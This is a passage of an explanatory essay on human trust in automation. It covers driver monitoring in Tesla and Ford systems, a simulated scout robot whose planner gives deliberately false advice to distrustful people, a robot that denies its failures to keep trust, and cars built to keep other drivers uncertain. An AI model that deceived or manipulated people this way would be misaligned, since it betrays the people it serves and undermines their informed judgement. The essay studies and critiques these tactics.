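| 4 | Large red icon, continuous tone | Slowed down and blocked Autopilot for the rest of the trip |

The first stage lasted up to about 15 seconds. Drivers could stop the warnings by nudging the wheel, turning a dial on it or pressing a stalk.

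BlueCruise's hands-free mode relies on a camera on the steering column. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but does not make rules, examined two fatal crashes in this mode. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026) explains that the system first warns drivers after they have looked away from the road for five seconds. At 75 mph, a car travels about 550 feet in that time. If the driver still does not look up, the system adds a continuous sound and an alert the driver can feel, then brakes to about 6 mph or to a stop.

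These sensors measure attention by detecting a driver's hands or gaze, and attention is only a proxy for trust. A driver who distrusts the car might still grab a ringing phone out of habit, while one who trusts it might stare at the road and daydream. The driver could also be drunk or half asleep, which Ford's camera system was not designed to detect. An inattentive driver is dangerous whatever the reason, so a car can usefully warn people without knowing how much they trust it. But the reason affects what would help. A driver who overestimates the car needs to know its limits, which an instruction to turn the wheel does not explain.

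### What drivers learned in a month

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit research group, has studied how drivers' behaviour changes in their first month with partial automation. CleanTechnica's *IIHS* (2020) describes a study in which 10 drivers had adaptive cruise control, which manages only speed, and 10 others also had lane centring. The two groups were equally attentive at first. After a month, drivers with Volvo's lane-centring system, Pilot Assist, were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*.

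Researchers from IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology later lent 29 people a Volvo with Pilot Assist for four weeks each. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that the drivers ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with the system on than when driving unassisted. Volvo improved the attention reminders during the study. People who drove before this update became more distracted over the month, while those who drove after it did not, though they were distracted more than 30% of the time throughout. The researchers could not tell whether the update made a difference, partly because they had also started recruiting people who drove more on highways.

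The Tesla study shows most clearly how people adapt to alerts. Mueller and colleagues followed 14 people, 12 of them men, who had never used partial automation before, while they drove a Model 3 as their own car for a month. Over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, they triggered 3,858 alerts. Only 72 went past the first stage, and 16 ended in a lockout, 12 of them for the same driver.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
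|---|---|---|
| Alerts that stopped at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Alerts that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |
| Alerts that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

Drivers learned to respond before the warnings escalated, but they also took their hands off the wheel more. In week 1, most alerts were false alarms, triggered when the driver had a hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough for the sensor to detect. By week 4, most alerts came when both hands were off. Together, the figures imply that hands-off alerts rose from roughly 50 to roughly 190 per 1,000 miles. Drivers may have seen little point in resting a hand on the wheel if the alert came anyway. They also took their hands off about a second sooner after an alert stopped than they had in week 1.

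The change in where drivers looked is less clear. Around first-stage alerts, they spent 9 percentage points more of their time looking down or over their shoulder in week 4 than in week 1. But they spent 8 points less looking at the car's central display, so their time watching the road may have barely changed. The alerts drew drivers' eyes from the road to the display, where the instruction appeared. Drivers watched the road 77% of the time before a first-stage alert and 56% during it.

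IIHS president David Harkey said that if the system trains drivers to think that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds", they will do exactly that.

### Less misuse, or better timing

Drivers may get fewer escalated warnings because they have become more attentive or because they have merely learned when the warnings come. To tell which, researchers need a measure that the monitor does not use, such as what drivers do with their hands and eyes, or how often they crash. Mueller and colleagues installed their own cameras, and the footage of hands and phones suggests that drivers mainly learned the timing of the warnings.

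The researchers analysed only the seconds around alerts, not whole trips, and had no usable gaze data for about a third of the first-stage alerts. They also had no comparison group of drivers without alerts, who might have become even more distracted. Sustained lapses did become rarer, which is probably a real benefit because crash risk rises the longer a driver looks away. The lockouts may also have deterred misuse, though the evidence for this comes largely from one person.

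Crashes investigated by the NTSB show that drivers can pass a camera's attention check without paying attention, although the check should be harder to pass than a steering sensor's because it measures something closer to attention. In San Antonio in 2024, a Ford in hands-free mode hit a stationary car at 74.7 mph. Its driver had looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the 30 seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds, he alternated between looking at the central screen, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. He got no alert in those five seconds because any look at the road of at least 0.2 seconds reset the timer, and the system rated him attentive with medium to high confidence.

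Euro NCAP, a European safety-rating programme, has a stricter test for its top ratings. The car must detect when a driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds out of 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. A monitor built to that standard would probably have flagged the San Antonio driver.

In Philadelphia a week later, another driver was probably holding a phone at the top of the steering wheel when her Ford hit two stationary cars. Investigators asked a stand-in driver to look at a phone held there, and the system consistently recorded him as looking through the windshield. The NTSB attributed both crashes partly to overreliance on the automation, but it had to infer overreliance from the drivers' behaviour, as the car does. The Philadelphia driver had been drinking and was travelling at about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, so she might have driven dangerously even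 without BlueCruise.

### Autopilot and its recall

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, analysed 956 reported crashes while investigating Tesla's Autopilot. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) excludes 489 of them, for reasons such as insufficient data or another vehicle being at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla struck something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 111, the car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering, and in 145 it left the road in slippery conditions. Foreseeable misuse apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's checks on drivers were too weak for a system that did so much of the driving. These counts do not show whether people crash more with Autopilot than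 without it, because they do not account for the miles driven in each case.

Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023, although it disagreed with NHTSA's findings, according to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024). The remedy was a software update that enlarged the warning text and made monitoring stricter just after a driver turned Autopilot on and when the car was near traffic controls off the highway. The update also suspended a driver's use of Autopilot for a week after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether a cabin camera was available. Drivers could choose to turn Autopilot on with one pull of a stalk instead of two, which was meant to reduce confusion about which functions were on.

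Nearly 99% of the cars had the update by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), but it is uncertain whether the update worked. NHTSA began investigating that question in April 2024, and its *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists 20 crashes of updated cars. The agency's testers found that, with the cabin camera covered, the update made no difference to when the warnings began. Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* quotes Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, as saying that Tesla tried to do as little as it could get away with.

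The update did not prevent the 20 crashes, but it could still have made crashes rarer. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the update, which would let the agency compare crash rates. The agency does not appear to have closed the inquiry.

Some drivers still seem to treat these cars as self-driving. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) describes a letter from Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, who cited 43 videos of people apparently asleep in moving Teslas, including 17 from 2026. He asked whether NHTSA had evaluated how well the safeguards work when drivers block the camera or wear sunglasses or hats. The videos can't be used to estimate how common sleeping is, because people chose to post them. NHTSA has also been investigating traffic violations and performance in poor visibility by Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable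 system, which still requires supervision.

The US has no performance standard for driver monitoring. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. In March 2026, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require monitors that add up short glances and can distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone.

### Who is responsible for overreliance

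NHTSA found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. Tesla helped create those expectations. A 2026 letter from Senator Markey's office cites a California judge's December 2025 ruling that the company had engaged in deceptive marketing around Autopilot. Yet Tesla says that its systems "require active driver supervision", according to Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos*. When a company advertises a car as nearly driving itself and then warns drivers who act as if it does, it is correcting a belief that it encouraged and profited from.

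Changing a product's name is less intrusive than monitoring drivers with a camera, because it requires no data about them. A new name would not be enough, though, because the drivers in the 2020 study were attentive at first and relaxed as they got used to the system. Carmakers can also design the system to keep drivers involved. The NTSB cites research in which drivers stayed more engaged when they shared the steering with the car, although the car then followed the centre of the lane less precisely.

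Drivers also need to know which hazards the car won't respond to. Above 65 mph, the cruise control in the Fords that crashed was designed not to slow down for stationary vehicles, because Ford wanted to avoid sudden braking for signs and bridges. The owner's manual told drivers to keep their eyes on the road but did not mention this limit, so even a careful reader would have trusted the car too much in the situation that led to both crashes.

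Ford's system saved a picture of each driver, taken two seconds before impact, although a camera can watch for distraction without storing pictures. Drivers had to agree to share data with Ford before first using BlueCruise, but owners could later opt out and keep using it. Someone who borrows the car may never see the request to share data.

The manufacturer also controls much of the evidence. Without Ford's help, investigators could not have established that BlueCruise was on in either crash. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median and killed* (Lambert, 2026) reports on a fatal crash. Tesla's data show that driver assistance was on, but the rest of the data are redacted. The NTSB wants NHTSA to require cars to record driver alerts and the state of the automation. Cars would then store more information about drivers, but investigators would depend less on a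 company with an interest in the outcome.

Locking a driver out is easier to justify than most ways of overriding a person's choice. It is not simply paternalism, because it also protects other people, and all three people who died in the Ford crashes were in other vehicles. But a car that slows down in a traffic lane can become the same kind of hazard that both Fords hit.

A record of warnings can make it easy to blame the driver, though sometimes the driver deserves the blame for other reasons. Global News' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026) reports on a crash that killed a woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the NTSB found the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot. If that is right, the case against the driver does not depend on a failure to watch the car.

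The San Antonio driver, by contrast, received two alerts in the last 30 seconds, so he had reason to know that he was not watching the road enough. But Ford's system had therefore detected his inattention twice, and it still let the car continue at highway speed. The NTSB named his failure to respond as the main cause, but also cited decades of research showing that people are poorly suited to supervising automation. Ford chose to rely on that supervision and set the rule that a 0.2-second glance was enough, so it shares responsibility for the result.

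## A robot that gives false advice to people who distrust it

A robot can adjust its plans for people who rely on it too little. In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) simulated a person and a scout robot searching 15 sites in a town for threats. When the person's trust was low, the robot's best plan could be to advise the opposite of what its sensors indicated.

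The robot enters each site first, scans it and advises the person whether to put on heavy protective gear. The gear prevents most injuries but takes time. The mission reward subtracts points for injury and for lost time, and the researchers' figures add up to these scores:

| | Person wears gear | Person goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | −61 | −110 |
| No threat | −50 | −6 |

On average, wearing gear scores better when the chance of a threat is above about 47%.

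### When false advice scores higher

The planner is a POMDP, like the one for clearing a table. It represents trust as a number from 0 to 1, which is also the probability that the person follows the robot's advice. Guo and colleagues compared two assumptions about what people do when they don't follow it. In the reverse-psychology model, they do the opposite of what the robot says. In the disuse model, they use their own judgement, based on a rougher danger estimate that the team received before the mission.

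Suppose the scan gives a 90% chance of a threat and the person's trust is 0.3. The average score is −59.9 with gear and −99.6 without it. Under the reverse-psychology model, a person given honest advice puts on the gear 30% of the time, for an average of −87.7. If the robot advises against the gear, the person puts it on 70% of the time, and the average improves to −71.8. When the false advice works, the person correctly believes that a threat is likely but is mistaken about the robot.

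If a person's trust in the robot is t, honest advice leads them to the better choice with probability t, and false advice does so with probability 1 − t. False advice scores higher at the current site whenever trust is below 0.5. At 0.5, the robot's advice has no influence. A trust of 0.1 is as useful to the robot as a trust of 0.9, because it can give false advice.

The planner therefore benefits from keeping low trust low. Trust falls when the advice turns out to be wrong, as false advice usually does, and this makes the person even more likely to do the opposite next time. The model also gives a failure twice the weight of a success. From a trust of 0.5, based on 50 units each of good and bad experience, one success raises trust to 0.55 and one failure lowers it to 0.42. Because trust falls faster than it rises, the planner sometimes gives false advice even to people whose trust is slightly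 above 0.5.

The reward penalizes only injury and lost time, which the person also wants to avoid. It does not count trust, so losing someone's trust lowers the robot's reward only if it leads to worse choices at the remaining sites. Under the reverse-psychology model, losing trust leads to better choices at those sites.

The robot stops giving false advice under the disuse model. Suppose the same person, with a trust of 0.3, would wear gear 60% of the time when deciding alone. They wear it 72% of the time after honest advice and 42% of the time after false advice. The gap of 30 percentage points equals their trust, so honest advice leads them to wear the gear more often at any level of trust above zero. High trust also raises the planner's score in this model, but only because its scan is better than the person's information. When Guo and colleagues had the planner treat the estimate from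 before the mission as the accurate one, it scored higher if people distrusted it and decided for themselves.

### Paying the robot to gain trust

To stop the robot from giving false advice, Guo and colleagues added a "trust-seeking" reward, which gives the robot a bonus each time its advice matches what the person finds at the site. The bonus shrinks from about 30 points at the first site to 6 at the fifth and 0.04 at the last, so that the robot builds trust early and then concentrates on the mission.

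In the example above, honest advice would earn the bonus 90% of the time and false advice 10% of the time. At the first site that difference is worth 24 points, more than the 16 that false advice saves. At the last site the difference is worth almost nothing, and the robot still gives false advice when only one encounter remains.

The researchers ran 10,000 simulated missions in each condition. These are the average mission rewards, with final trust in brackets, for an accurate robot and people whose trust starts at 0.33:

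| Robot's plan | People who do the opposite | People who use their own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes they do the opposite | −768 (0.22) | −809 (0.22) |
| Same, with the trust bonus | −833 (0.35) | −763 (0.35) |
| Assumes they use their own judgement | −878 (0.48) | −711 (0.48) |

With people who do the opposite of what the robot advises, the bonus lowers the mission score by 65 points. It raises final trust from 0.22 to 0.35, but that is barely higher than at the start, so these people still reject most of the robot's honest advice. When trust starts at 0.67, the bonus lowers the score by only 3 points and raises final trust from 0.60 to 0.63.

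In the table, when distrustful people use their own judgement, a robot that assumes they do the opposite of its advice scores 98 points less than one that assumes correctly. If only mission reward matters, a designer choosing between the top and bottom rows should assume reverse psychology only if at least 47% of distrustful people behave that way.

Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, reward the robot when a score based on trust rises and penalize it when the score falls. These gains and losses largely cancel, so the designer can limit in advance how much mission reward the robot gives up. With a limit of zero, the simulated robot still reversed its advice when trust was low, but with a limit of 300 points it gave honest advice in most situations. At that setting, however, the planner assigned a higher value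 to starting with a distrustful person than with a trusting one, apparently because there was more trust left to gain.

Both repairs trade honesty off against mission reward. A simpler repair is a rule that the robot's advice must match its own estimate, which would hold at the last site too. The planner in the bottom row of the table gives honest advice, so its results suggest how much mission reward would be lost under this rule. The robot could reduce that loss by showing people its scan result, so that those who ignore its advice at least have better information.

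### Whether distrustful people do the opposite

These simulations represent people with formulas, so the results show what follows from an assumption about behaviour, not whether that assumption is true. Guo and colleagues support the assumption with a study of reverse psychology between people. According to Simply Psychology's *Reverse Psychology*, about two in three people in that study reported using the tactic. This is evidence that people try it on each other, but not that distrustful people defy robots.

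Experiments with real people give little support to the assumption that people with low trust do the opposite of what a robot advises. In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022), 45 people searched 100 virtual houses with advice from a drone. The drone's planner used this reverse-psychology assumption and included a trust bonus. It predicted people's trust ratings with a typical error of about 13 points out of 100, but the researchers did not test the assumption itself.

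A later experiment allows a rough check of the two models. In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023), 24 students searched 40 sites with a robot that did not adapt to their priorities. Their trust averaged 0.42, so the reverse-psychology model predicts that they would follow the robot's advice at about 17 sites, but they followed it at 28. The disuse model fits this result if people who ignored the advice happened to make the choice it recommended about half the time. The researchers had by then adopted a version of the disuse model. The check is rough because a rating on a slider is not a probability of following advice, and because the average could include a few people who did the opposite of what the robot advised.

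When there are only two options, a person who ignores the robot and a person who defies it may do the same thing. *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction* offers a way to distinguish them by defining reactance as occurring when a warning makes people less likely to take a necessary action than they would have been without it. Measuring this requires a comparison group that gets no advice, which neither experiment had.

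If the assumption is wrong, some people are more likely than others to be harmed. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) classed 25 of 130 participants as "disbelievers", whose trust in an automated threat detector stayed low. In the drone experiment, Bhat and colleagues found that disbelievers tended to be less extroverted and less agreeable, and to expect less of automation. A planner built on reverse psychology would give most of its false advice to such people, who may simply be cautious.

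### A robot that misled real people

Losey and Sadigh, whose simulated robot carried one plate to make a person carry more, also tested a misleading robot on people. They began with a simulation in which a person and a robot pushed a table towards a goal. The robot first pulled the table away from the goal, so the person thought it cared little about getting there and took over. Both did better than when the robot pushed towards the goal throughout. But if the simulated person did not learn from the robot's movements, the tactic could do worse than simply pushing towards the goal.

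Ten volunteers then used a keyboard to balance a virtual pendulum while a robot also applied force to it. One version of the robot always helped, while the other tipped the pendulum at the start of the task because its objectives included getting people more involved. With the second version, people spent more of their time controlling the pendulum, but it stayed upright for less of the time.

They also misjudged the robot's goal. Both versions were trying to keep the pendulum upright, but agreement that this was the goal averaged 5.6 on a seven-point scale for the helpful version and 3.45 for the other. Yet they felt they understood both versions about equally well (5.45 and 5.05, not a significant difference). A robot can therefore mislead people about its goals without their noticing. The experiment does not show that a planner would discover the tactic with real people, because the researchers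 programmed the tipping themselves.

### What a trust reward does with an excuse

The scout's trust bonus encourages honesty because, in the simulation, only correct advice raises trust. Real robots can also affect trust by what they say after a mistake. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, Mangalindan and colleagues analysed data from 16 people who chose between sending a simulated hospital robot to deliver medicine by itself and steering it by hand. After a failure, the robot gave one of four kinds of message. A denial, for example, said that it had made no mistake and that nobody had been there to take the delivery. The researchers estimated how each message affected trust, which their model treats as either high or low:

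| Message after a failure | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | 88% | 0% |
| Short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Apology and promise | 67% | 4% |

Denying a failure was best at preventing a loss of trust, and a long explanation was best at restoring trust. A planner that was rewarded for trust and looked one step ahead would deny the failure whenever it estimated more than a 42% chance that the person's trust was high, and would otherwise give a long explanation. Its calculation would not include whether the denial was true.

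A denial that kept trust high would have encouraged participants to send the robot alone, which earned fewer points on average than steering by hand but took less effort. A successful delivery by the robot earned 50 points, a failure lost 100, and steering by hand earned 30. The robot succeeded 75% of the time, so sending it alone earned 12.5 points on average. People with high trust sent it alone on at least 91% of deliveries, compared with about half for people with low trust.

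The estimates are uncertain because they rest on at most about 240 failures, divided among four messages. Each delivery also used a robot with a new name, so nobody could learn that a particular robot always blamed someone else. Denials might work much less well if the same robot repeated them.

Mangalindan and colleagues consider a truthful denial acceptable but advise against denial when the robot is at fault. Designers could make a planner follow this advice only by checking its messages against a record of what went wrong. This check would not stop a robot from winning trust without evidence. In *Using Speech to Reduce Loss of Trust in Humanoid Social Robots* (2022), 227 people watched videos of a humanoid, and speech prevented almost all of the trust loss seen with a silent, faulty robot. Naderi and colleagues suggest giving people something to check, such as a photo of the workspace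 and a confidence score, which is harder to use in support of a false excuse.

### Four tests for manipulation

Guo and colleagues describe the scout's false advice as manipulative. Carroll and colleagues find that definitions of manipulation by AI depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and the scout is a useful test case for each.

The scout has an incentive to influence people, since its advice changes their trust and their trust affects its reward. The honest planner that assumes people use their own judgement also has one, because it scores higher when they trust it. Such an incentive is a reason to inspect a system, but it does not show that the system manipulates anyone.

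Intent separates the two planners better. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. To look for such planning, they say, one can change how the system's actions affect the world and see whether its behaviour adapts. Guo and colleagues in effect did this when they changed the assumption about distrustful people and the false advice disappeared. The pendulum robot would fail this test because it followed a fixed rule, so any intent to mislead was the researchers'. The test is harder to apply to a language model because its assumptions about people are not written down where anyone can read them.

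Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. The simulated people have a level of trust but no opinions about the robot's motives, so only an experiment with real people could show whether the scout's method is covert. Asking participants whether a robot influenced them is an unreliable test, because the question can lead them to say yes.

Definitions also differ on what must be hidden. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a person towards an objective that is hidden from them. The person shares the scout's objective of a quick mission without injuries, so by this definition the scout does not manipulate them. The pendulum robot does manipulate people, because they did not know it was trying to make them do more of the work. It seems wrong to clear the scout on these grounds, since people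 can object to a method even when they share the goal.

Whether the false advice is harmful depends on what we compare it with. One definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss counts an action as harmful if the person would have been better off overall without it. Compared with the honest planner, the scout's false advice gains 110 points with people who do the opposite of what it advises and loses 98 with people who use their own judgement. The mission reward also leaves out later missions, in which someone whose trust is 0.22 might refuse to use an accurate robot. Some would say that bypassing a person's judgement harms them even if it saves them from injury. If manipulation required harm, a designer would have to find out how people respond to the scout before they could tell whether it was manipulative.

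### Whether a machine can manipulate without intentions

Some philosophers define manipulation as intentional influence. On a strict reading of this definition, the scout cannot manipulate anyone, because it only compares scores. This view is somewhat plausible, since the scout's model contains a number for trust but nothing that represents honesty or being misled. But it also implies that nobody manipulated the person, because the researchers did not ask for false advice either.

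*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) replies that a system can have intent without reasoning as a human does, if its behaviour forms a systematic pattern that brings about an outcome. This distinguishes the scout from a robot that gives bad advice because its sensor is broken. The standard is low enough that a chess program would count as intending to win. That is acceptable for finding systems that need changing, but a poor basis for blame.

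Another reply is to ignore intent and judge a system only by its effects on people. Carroll and colleagues point out that this standard could cover a robot that misled someone once, by chance, while trying out actions during training. The scout's false advice is more worrying because the robot would repeat it whenever the same conditions arose.

The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that people can manipulate others without being aware of any intent to do so, if they pursue an aim and are reckless about how they achieve it. This standard suits designers better than machines. A company that knew of Guo and colleagues' result, and still combined the reverse-psychology model with a reward that ignored trust, would be reckless even if nobody there wanted to deceive anyone. Carroll and colleagues also insist that designers remain responsible even if we attribute intent to their system.

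## A self-driving car that keeps other drivers uncertain

The scout robot advised a teammate, but a self-driving car also affects strangers, such as the driver in the next lane. Drivers who learn that the car will always brake to avoid a crash can take advantage of it by refusing to let it merge. Some researchers have therefore designed cars to be hard to predict, so that other drivers stay cautious.

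### Taking advantage of a polite car

*Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes an online game in which participants and a self-driving car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. Whoever started closer had the right of way, and participants earned more the sooner they got across. For one group, the car always backed off to avoid a collision. Sixteen people in this group forced the car off the bridge, and all of them did it more than once. One explained that the car was "completely submissive". Only 32% of the group called their own driving fair, while 91% called the car's driving fair.

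People may be more willing to exploit machines than other people, but this varies by country. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) compared players in the United States and Japan. In one game, a player whose partner had already cooperated could either give both players 70 points or keep 100 and leave the partner with nothing. In the United States, 75% shared with a human partner but 34% with an AI. In Japan, 66% shared with a human and 56% with an AI, which is not a significant difference.

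The evidence from real roads is harder to interpret. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, used recordings from Waymo's self-driving cars. Drivers who cut in front of a Waymo car typically left a gap of 7.6 metres, compared with 9.6 metres in front of a human driver. The difference remained when comparing cars travelling at similar speeds. But gaps under 5 metres were rarer in front of the Waymo car (9% of cases, against 14%). Drivers who cut in front of it were also typically about 7 km/h faster than the Waymo, so the gap was usually widening.

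Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations. Drivers may be exploiting a car that gives way, or they may have correctly learned that it brakes reliably and that a shorter gap is safe. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) cites a third possibility, that drivers respond more to their general trust in the technology than to how the car drives. If drivers have learned something true about the car, making it unpredictable would leave them less informed.

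### Influence over repeated encounters

Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, say that a robot influences a person when its behaviour changes what the person does in a way that earns the robot more reward. They first showed that this influence fades with repeated encounters. In their experiment, 45 people online and 10 using a steering wheel each met a simulated car 36 times. The car tried to slow them down, for example by merging in front of them. Many gave way at first, but by the end the online participants chose to pass the car more often and those using the wheel got further along the road.

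The car's planner had assumed that people always respond to a given move in the same way. Sagheb and colleagues replaced this assumption with two hidden variables. One is the person's current strategy, such as driving aggressively or defensively. The other is the rules by which the person changes strategy, which can themselves shift as the person gets to know the car. The new planner is related to the POMDP, and in it the car observes both vehicles' positions but has to infer these two variables. The car can therefore predict that merging in front of someone today will make them speed up to block it next week.

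A robot can keep its influence over people by being unpredictable, though the framework does not require this. In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022) introduced a reward for keeping people unsure of the robot's goals. They tested it on 11 people who repeatedly crossed a room in the path of a drone. A drone with this reward sometimes gave way when the person was far away and sometimes only when the person was close. Over 25 crossings, it spent less time backing up than a drone that always gave way at the same distance.

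In the 2025 driving study, 20 people met each of three simulated cars 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. One car used the full framework, one used a fixed model of the driver, and one used a fixed model with random noise added to its movements. The car with the full framework slowed people down more than the other two. It also had the fewest collisions at the intersection, but on the highway it had about as many as the car with random noise. Participants found it the hardest to predict.

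Sagheb and colleagues describe such a car as encouraging safe driving, but its reward increased as the other driver went slower, with a penalty for collisions. The reward included no speed limit, so it favored slowing a careful driver as much as a reckless one.

### How BAIT trades influence against trust

Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, tried to keep this influence while losing less trust. Their controller is for a car that must merge repeatedly in front of the same driver. It makes a slow estimate of how far the driver expects the car to give way, and a fast estimate of how much the driver currently cares about getting ahead compared with avoiding a collision. The two are linked because a driver who expects the car to give way is likely to drive more aggressively.

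The controller keeps 20 guesses about the driver's expectation and, for each one, 50 guesses about the driver's strategy. It gives more weight to guesses that fit how the driver has just steered and accelerated. It also updates its slow estimate of the driver's expectation from the gap between the cars and how fast that gap is closing, assuming that a driver who sees the car merge aggressively will expect it to give way less.

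The car then compares 100 possible sequences of movements and predicts how each would change the driver's expectation. It scores them with a cost, where lower is better:

belief cost = β × influence cost + (1 − β) × trust cost

influence cost = 0.8(1 − H)² + 0.2φ²

trust cost = 0.9H² + 0.1(1 − φ)²

φ is the driver's expectation, which we can treat as the probability they give to the car yielding. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 when the driver thinks the chances are even and 0 when they are certain. The designer chooses β to set the balance between trust and influence, from pure trust at 0 to pure influence at 1.

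| What the driver expects | Influence cost | Trust cost |
|---|---|---|
| The car will certainly yield | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| The chances are even | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| The car will certainly not yield | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The influence cost is lowest when the driver thinks the car has about a one in three chance of yielding. It is high even when the driver is sure the car will push in, so the controller is designed mainly to keep the driver uncertain, and only slightly to make the car seem assertive.

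The adaptive version of BAIT switches between the two costs from one merge to the next instead of blending them. It uses only the influence cost if fewer than 60% of its last five merges succeeded, or if it estimates that the driver's expectation of yielding has risen above 0.7. Otherwise it uses only the trust cost.

The controller treats safety as a separate limit. It in effect discards any sequence whose predicted task cost, which covers both collisions and failure to merge, is too high, regardless of how much influence the sequence would have. But the prediction depends on the same model of the driver, so the limit could fail when the driver does something the model does not predict. The limit also applies to the average cost plus one standard deviation, which is less strict than a limit on the worst case.

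### What 30 drivers thought of it

Thirty people used a steering wheel and pedals to drive a simulated car through 20 merges with each of three versions of BAIT. They then rated each version from 1 to 7. These are the median ratings:

| Version | Trust | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable (pure trust) | 5 | 5 |
| Adaptive | 3 | 4 |
| Pure influence | 2 | 2 |

People made the most progress against the predictable car, and their progress increased over successive merges, which suggests that they learned to exploit it. The adaptive car held them back significantly more than the predictable one did. It held its place in traffic about as well as the pure-influence car. The difference between those two was not significant (p = 0.811), but this does not prove that they were equally effective.

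Mun and colleagues say that the adaptive car preserves trust. Participants trusted it significantly more than the pure-influence car, but its median trust rating was 3, below the middle of the scale, so at least half of them leaned towards distrust. The median rating for feeling tense or uneasy was 5 for both cars, compared with 3 for the predictable car.

The word "trust" also has two meanings here. In the controller, it means that the driver can predict what the car will do, ideally that it will yield. Participants rated whether they trusted the car to behave safely, which is closer to Lee and See's definition. A driver may have the first kind of trust without the second, for example when they can predict that a car will cut them off. The predictable car also let people go first, so the ratings can't show which of these made people trust it.

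Participants may have been right to trust the other two cars less. Mun and colleagues argue that unpredictability narrows safety margins, but they do not report collisions or distances between the cars for the participants. Without those figures, we can't tell whether the low ratings were accurate. The team also ran the adaptive controller on a small electric vehicle, which merged in front of a human driver ten times. The test shows that the controller runs fast enough for a real car, but not how other road users would respond to it.

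### Drivers who were built to be cautious

Before the user study, Mun and colleagues tested BAIT on simulated drivers. They programmed these drivers to become more cautious when uncertain whether the car would yield, meaning they put the chance between about 21% and 79%. Drivers who stayed more certain than that for six steps became aggressive. A car that kept such drivers uncertain was bound to do well, so the simulated benefit follows partly from how the drivers were programmed.

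Mun and colleagues also simulated a car programmed to favour being predictable and assertive. Simulated drivers made as much progress against it as against the predictable, polite car, and the researchers concluded that a car's influence depends on its predictability, not on whether drivers believe it will yield. That conclusion matters for the ethics, but the comparison behind it is unreliable because the same rule made simulated drivers aggressive whenever they were certain, even if they were certain that the car would not yield. A real driver who is sure that a car is about to move into their lane has a good reason to slow down. The user study could not check the result because no participant drove alongside a predictable, assertive car.

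The experiments with people give the assumption some support, because drivers made less progress against the less predictable cars. But those cars may just have pushed in more. Other evidence suggests that uncertainty affects people in different ways. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), participants described some automated cars as aggressive or hard to read. Of 13 who said how they had reacted, seven became more conservative and five took the initiative. One of them would overtake a car that looked dangerous so that its changes of speed could not affect them. A controller that makes most drivers hesitate and some accelerate could be more dangerous than its average effect suggests.

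### Influencing people who have not agreed

In most of the earlier cases, the robot influenced the person using it. Even the driver whom a car monitors for inattention chose to turn on the automation. But the driver in the next lane has not bought the self-driving car or accepted any terms, and cannot switch the controller off. They may not even know that the other car is automated. A successful merge mainly benefits the passenger in the self-driving car.

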